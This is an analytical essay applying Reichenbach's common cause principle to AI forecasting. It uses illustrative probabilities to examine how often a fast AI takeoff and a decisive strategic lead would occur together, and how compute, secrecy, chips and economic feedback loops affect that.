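A leader that holds a 50-fold gap for four months has been through a fast takeoff but probably does not have a decisive lead, so the first can occur without the second. How often they occur together depends on what connects them. In the 1950s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out what it means for two events to share a cause.

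### Reichenbach's test

Reichenbach's book *The Direction of Time* appeared in 1956, after his death. It deals with pairs of events that coincide more often than chance would allow. He argued that either one event causes the other or some earlier event causes both. Let $F$ be a fast takeoff, $D$ a decisive lead and $X$ a software-only explosion. For $X$ to be a common cause in his sense, four conditions must hold:

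$$P(F \cap D \mid X) = P(F \mid X)\,P(D \mid X)$$

$$P(F \cap D \mid \overline{X}) = P(F \mid \overline{X})\,P(D \mid \overline{X})$$

$$P(F \mid X) > P(F \mid \overline{X}), \qquad P(D \mid X) > P(D \mid \overline{X})$$

The bar over $X$ means that no explosion happens. Under the first two conditions, fast takeoff and a decisive lead are uncorrelated once we know whether an explosion happened, so learning that takeoff was fast should not change our estimate of the chance of a decisive lead. In Reichenbach's term, $X$ "screens off" one outcome from the other. Under the last two conditions, an explosion makes each outcome more likely.

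Reichenbach's own example is a travelling theatre company whose two leading actors fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example numbers. The food is bad on 10 percent of nights, and each actor falls ill on 80 percent of those nights and on 10 percent of the others, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9 percent of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3 percent. On nights with bad food, knowing that the leading man is ill doesn't change the probability that the leading lady is ill.

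### The same calculation for AI

The inputs here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Give the explosion a chance of 50 percent, close to the share of draws in which Tadepalli's simulation produced one. Suppose that a fast takeoff has a chance of 80 percent with an explosion and 10 percent without one, and a decisive lead 40 percent with an explosion and 5 percent without. If the explosion screens off the two outcomes, the four combinations have these probabilities:

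| | Decisive lead | No decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 16.25% | 28.75% |
| No fast takeoff | 6.25% | 48.75% |

A fast takeoff then has an overall chance of 45 percent, and a decisive lead has a chance of 22.5 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 10 percent chance of both, but the true figure is 16 percent. Given a fast takeoff, the chance of a decisive lead rises from 22.5 to 36 percent.

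Treating the outcomes as a single risk errs in the opposite direction. With a 45 percent chance of fast takeoff, it would put the chance of a decisive lead at 45 percent too, twice the right number. In this example, 64 percent of fast takeoffs leave nobody with a decisive lead. The 16 percent chance of both outcomes is about halfway between what independence would give and the maximum of 22.5 percent, which would require every decisive lead to come with a fast takeoff.

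Even if a software-only intelligence explosion accounts for the whole correlation between fast takeoff and a decisive lead, each may often occur without the other. Suppose the explosion has a 40 percent chance of happening, neither outcome can happen without it, and each independently has a 50 percent chance if it happens. Each outcome then has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance of both is only 10 percent. For the two to almost always occur together, the explosion would have to cause both nearly every time it happened.

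The error from multiplying has a simple formula. With $p$ as the chance of an explosion, the joint probability exceeds the product by

$$p(1-p)\,\big[P(F \mid X) - P(F \mid \overline{X})\big]\,\big[P(D \mid X) - P(D \mid \overline{X})\big]$$

The correlation matters only if both brackets are large. In the table below, each row after the first changes only the inputs it lists.

| Inputs | Fast takeoff | Decisive lead | Both, multiplied | Both, actual | Decisive lead given fast takeoff |
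|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 45% | 22.5% | 10.1% | 16.3% | 36% |
| Explosion 20% | 24% | 12% | 2.9% | 6.8% | 28% |
| Explosion 80% | 66% | 33% | 21.8% | 25.7% | 39% |
| Fast takeoff 60% with an explosion, 40% without | 50% | 22.5% | 11.3% | 13.0% | 26% |
| Decisive lead 10% with an explosion | 45% | 7.5% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Decisive lead 20% without an explosion | 45% | 30% | 13.5% | 17.0% | 38% |

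Multiplying the probabilities of fast takeoff and a decisive lead understates the risk of getting both. The error is largest in percentage points when a software-only intelligence explosion has a 50 percent chance of happening, but largest as a ratio when an explosion is unlikely. A sceptic who puts the chance of an explosion at 20 percent and multiplies will understate the joint risk by a factor of 2.4.

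The fifth row fits the evidence on how capability leads convert into power better than the first. If a 50-fold gap lasting four months usually isn't decisive, 40 percent is a high estimate of the chance of a decisive lead after an explosion. If that chance is 10 percent, a fast takeoff still raises the chance of a decisive lead, but only from 7.5 to 9 percent, and most of the danger of a fast takeoff comes from something other than a decisive lead.

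### Whether the explosion screens off the outcomes

These calculations assume that the first two of Reichenbach's conditions hold, which is probably false because an explosion is a matter of degree. With *r* at 1.07, progress in the simple model accelerates so slowly that the first two years after full automation bring neither a fast takeoff nor a wide gap, while an *r* of 1.89 could produce both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when a cause has many possible values, sorting them into "present" and "absent" need not screen off its effects.

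Suppose the 50 percent chance of an explosion is split equally between strong and mild ones. A strong explosion always brings a fast takeoff and brings a decisive lead 70 percent of the time. A mild one brings a fast takeoff 60 percent of the time and a decisive lead 10 percent of the time. Within each type, the two outcomes are independent. Averaged over both types, the chances of a fast takeoff and a decisive lead are still 80 and 40 percent, but both now occur in 19 percent of cases instead of 16. Among explosions alone, the chance of a decisive lead is 48 percent if takeoff was fast and 10 percent if it was not. Most of the correlation remains even when we know there was an explosion.

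Speed also affects the lead directly. In Ord's warning about rivals a few months behind, automated research makes progress fast, and fast progress widens the gap. Reichenbach would count the fast progress as a cause of the wider gap.

Even "causing" may be too strong for the first part of that chain. If the leader is ahead by a fixed amount of time and rivals don't copy it, the gap is the leader's own improvement over that time. A fast takeoff is rapid improvement by the leader over a year, so both describe the same curve. The encyclopedia gives a similar case, a dartboard with one marked region inside another. A dart that lands in the inner region always lands in the outer one too, so the two events are correlated, though neither causes the other and the throw does not screen them off. Many philosophers conclude that the common cause principle applies only to events that are properly distinct.

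A fast takeoff and a wide gap are therefore close to being one risk. A decisive lead is a separate event because it also depends on how far behind the rivals started, how much they can copy, and whether the leader can turn the gap into power in time, all of which can vary a great deal at the same takeoff speed.

The distinction matters in practice because a rule that shrinks the lead may not slow takeoff. Ord's list of possible restrictions on self-improving AI includes limits on how much capability may rise in a month. A limit of one doubling every three months on every developer's software would cap the speed of progress and also keep a rival three months behind within a factor of two of the leader. Requiring the leader to sell its newest model to competitors would shrink the lead but leave the speed unchanged or even increase it.

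The explosion, strictly defined, may also be the wrong cause to hold fixed. In Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the initial speed-up matters far more over a year than the feedback does. At their middle value for the initial speed-up, a year would yield about four years of progress at the earlier pace even if the pace never rose again, and a three-month head start would be worth a full year. A fast takeoff and a wide gap could therefore both occur with *r* below 1, which is why the fourth row of the table sets the chance of a fast takeoff without an explosion at 40 percent. On this account, full automation is the common cause, and feedback from better software to faster research mostly determines how extreme the results become.

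### Other causes that the two outcomes share

If two events have two separate common causes, holding one cause constant leaves the events correlated through the other. Concentrated compute is the clearest second cause of fast takeoff and a decisive lead. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that whoever owns the most AI chips and starts with the best algorithms can run the faster explosion and reach advanced capabilities first. In the worked example, the leader's progress diverges 13 months after full automation. If two equal developers merged, they would have twice the compute for running AI researchers, and their progress would diverge after six and a half months. A third developer of the original size would still need 13. The merger would therefore both speed up takeoff and lengthen the lead.

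Concentrated compute could make both outcomes more likely even without an explosion. Suppose that in the half of cases with no explosion, one developer controls most of the compute a fifth of the time, and that this raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 5 to 30 percent and of a decisive lead from 2 to 17 percent. The averages stay at 10 and 5 percent, but both outcomes occur together in 1.1 percent of these cases, rather than the 0.5 percent expected if they were independent. A decisive lead is then about twice as likely as average when takeoff is fast, though the combination remains rare.

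Secrecy helps preserve a lead by slowing the diffusion of advances to rivals. It can also make takeoff faster, because a regulator, a court order or a rival's ultimatum is less likely to slow a secret takeoff. Governments can slow a takeoff only if they know about it, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either inadequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

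But some secrecy would result from the explosion, since spying gets harder once AI systems replace the people who know the secrets. A commenter on Forethought's essay about national growth argued that a developer further into its explosion than its adversaries would also become much harder for them to hack. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. Because this kind of secrecy is a step between the explosion and the lead, a forecaster who also counted it as an independent cause would count the same risk twice.

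Shared causes can also make both a fast takeoff and a decisive lead less likely. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would do this, as would an agreement among governments to limit automated research. Other factors make a fast takeoff more likely but a decisive lead less likely. If developers released the weights of their best models, everyone's research would speed up, but nobody's lead would last. Close competition may have a similar effect, since a developer whose rivals are a few weeks behind has reason to rush but would gain little lead by doing so.

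### The four combinations

**Fast takeoff with a decisive lead.** In this scenario, a company three months ahead automates its research and keeps its newest systems to itself. Returns to research stay well above 1 for a year. When its lead is widest, the company disables its main rival's training runs, the last resort described in the four-month case. Its lead then keeps growing when it would otherwise have closed.

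**Fast takeoff without a decisive lead.** Three companies might automate their research within the same week. With *r* at 1.5, the first would then be ahead of the last by a factor of only about 1.9 one month before divergence, compared with 64 if the last were three months behind. The leader might also sell each new model at once, so that its customers' research sped up with its own. Or rivals could combine. In 2019 Kokotajlo set out to test the view that other projects would always be only slightly less powerful than the front-runner and that coalitions would form against it. The simple model gives this view some support. If two rivals, each three months late and each with as much compute as the leader, pooled their chips and research, they would overtake it six months after its full automation.

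In the illustrative numbers, the most likely outcome of a fast takeoff is that no one gains a decisive lead. That could still be disastrous, because rivals racing at that speed would have little time to check what their systems were doing, and several groups would hold very dangerous capabilities instead of one.

A country could gain a decisive lead without a fast takeoff. For example, a government might merge its country's data centres, buy most of the world's new chips for a decade and refuse to export any. If returns to research (*r*) were 0.7, progress would never accelerate, because *r* is below 1. But with ten times its rival's compute for running AI researchers, the country would still end up with software about 200 times as good as its rival's in the simple model. It could use that advantage to build factories, robots and more chips, much as the leading blocs in RAND's simulations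 accumulate hardware. Forethought points out that a country could gain a decisive advantage by growth alone, without acting aggressively towards other countries or breaking any international norm.

Over the ten years this route takes, rivals can see the lead growing and respond by building chip factories, forming a trading bloc or threatening war. The 5 percent chance in the example reflects that, though a reader who expects other countries to respond poorly could reasonably choose a higher figure.

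In a world with neither a fast takeoff nor a decisive lead, ideas get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them, several companies sell similar models, and progress continues at roughly the present pace. Work and war could still change greatly over two decades. This is the most common outcome in the example only because half the probability went to worlds without an intelligence explosion, where fast takeoffs were rare.

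### Acceleration through chips

AI progress could still accelerate without a software-only explosion. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI systems can improve software, improve chip designs and chipmaking technology, or, with robots, build more chip factories. The essay predicts that AI will automate these loops in that order, and combines them into three kinds of explosion.

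| Type | Work that AI automates | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to improve, in factors of ten | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| AI-technology | Also chip research and design | Many months, to refit factories and print chips | About 75% | About 18 | Also semiconductor suppliers, as in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
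| Full-stack | Also mining, construction and factory work | Years, to build factories | About 90% | About 23 | Also the wider industrial base, including China and the Gulf states |

Forethought describes the figures as very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Taken at face value, they imply that in the 50 percent of cases where software alone would not produce accelerating progress, software and chip technology together still would in half, and the full set of feedback loops eventually would in four fifths.

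Such an acceleration would start slowly, because new chips take months to make and new factories take years to build, but it might be faster by the end. The essay puts the theoretical upper limit at about 100 times today's pace, with effective compute (the combined effect of more chips and better software) doubling every day or so. It cites fruit flies as evidence that matter capable of computing can multiply this quickly, since their population, and so their number of brains, can double in days. This evidence is weak, as the essay partly admits, because a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs.

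The order of the loops also affects who ends up ahead. The essay describes a "bumpy" scenario in which a software explosion stalls after about a thousandfold improvement, and the chip loops begin later and somewhat slowly. In the worked example with a ceiling at that level, the rival has caught up three months after the leader stops. The second acceleration would then begin with the two sides' software roughly equal and would favour whoever could build the most chips. The fast takeoff and the decisive lead would be separate risks, because the takeoff would have come first, in an American company, while the lead might come years later, in a country with a strong industrial base and few planning restrictions.

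In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips before software progress slows. The leader's progress would not level off and give rivals a chance to catch up. The leader would still need chip factories owned by other companies in other countries, and those companies could ask for a share of the power or refuse to help.

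### Acceleration through the wider economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds research funding to these loops. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

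In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their results for a general audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent would double steady growth. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold for explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods.

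The 13 percent depends on a generous assumption. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks done by AI and tasks done by people to 1, so the tasks left to people can never limit output. The economists think such limits are important in reality and would make additional AI workers add less and less. They also show that growth could still be explosive if AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. The same race between automation and human bottlenecks occurs inside an AI laboratory.

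An economy just above the threshold might still take many decades to reach the point where the model breaks down. In the economists' illustrative calculation, which leaves out the bottlenecks, an economy with fully automated software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere reaches that point within six years. The last of those years would bring far more progress than the first, so a fast takeoff could come at the end of a long, public build-up that gave rivals years to anticipate it.

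This route is also hard to combine with secrecy. The economic loop runs on income from selling AI, and those sales would pass much of the gain to customers, including rivals. A country is better placed, because its firms can sell to one another and restrict only exports. The model has a single economy and does not predict which country would win, but Forethought's finding that a leading nation would have to try hard to outgrow the rest applies here too. Acceleration through the economy would tend to favour large states with chips, factories and a big home market much more than a single laboratory with a three-month lead.
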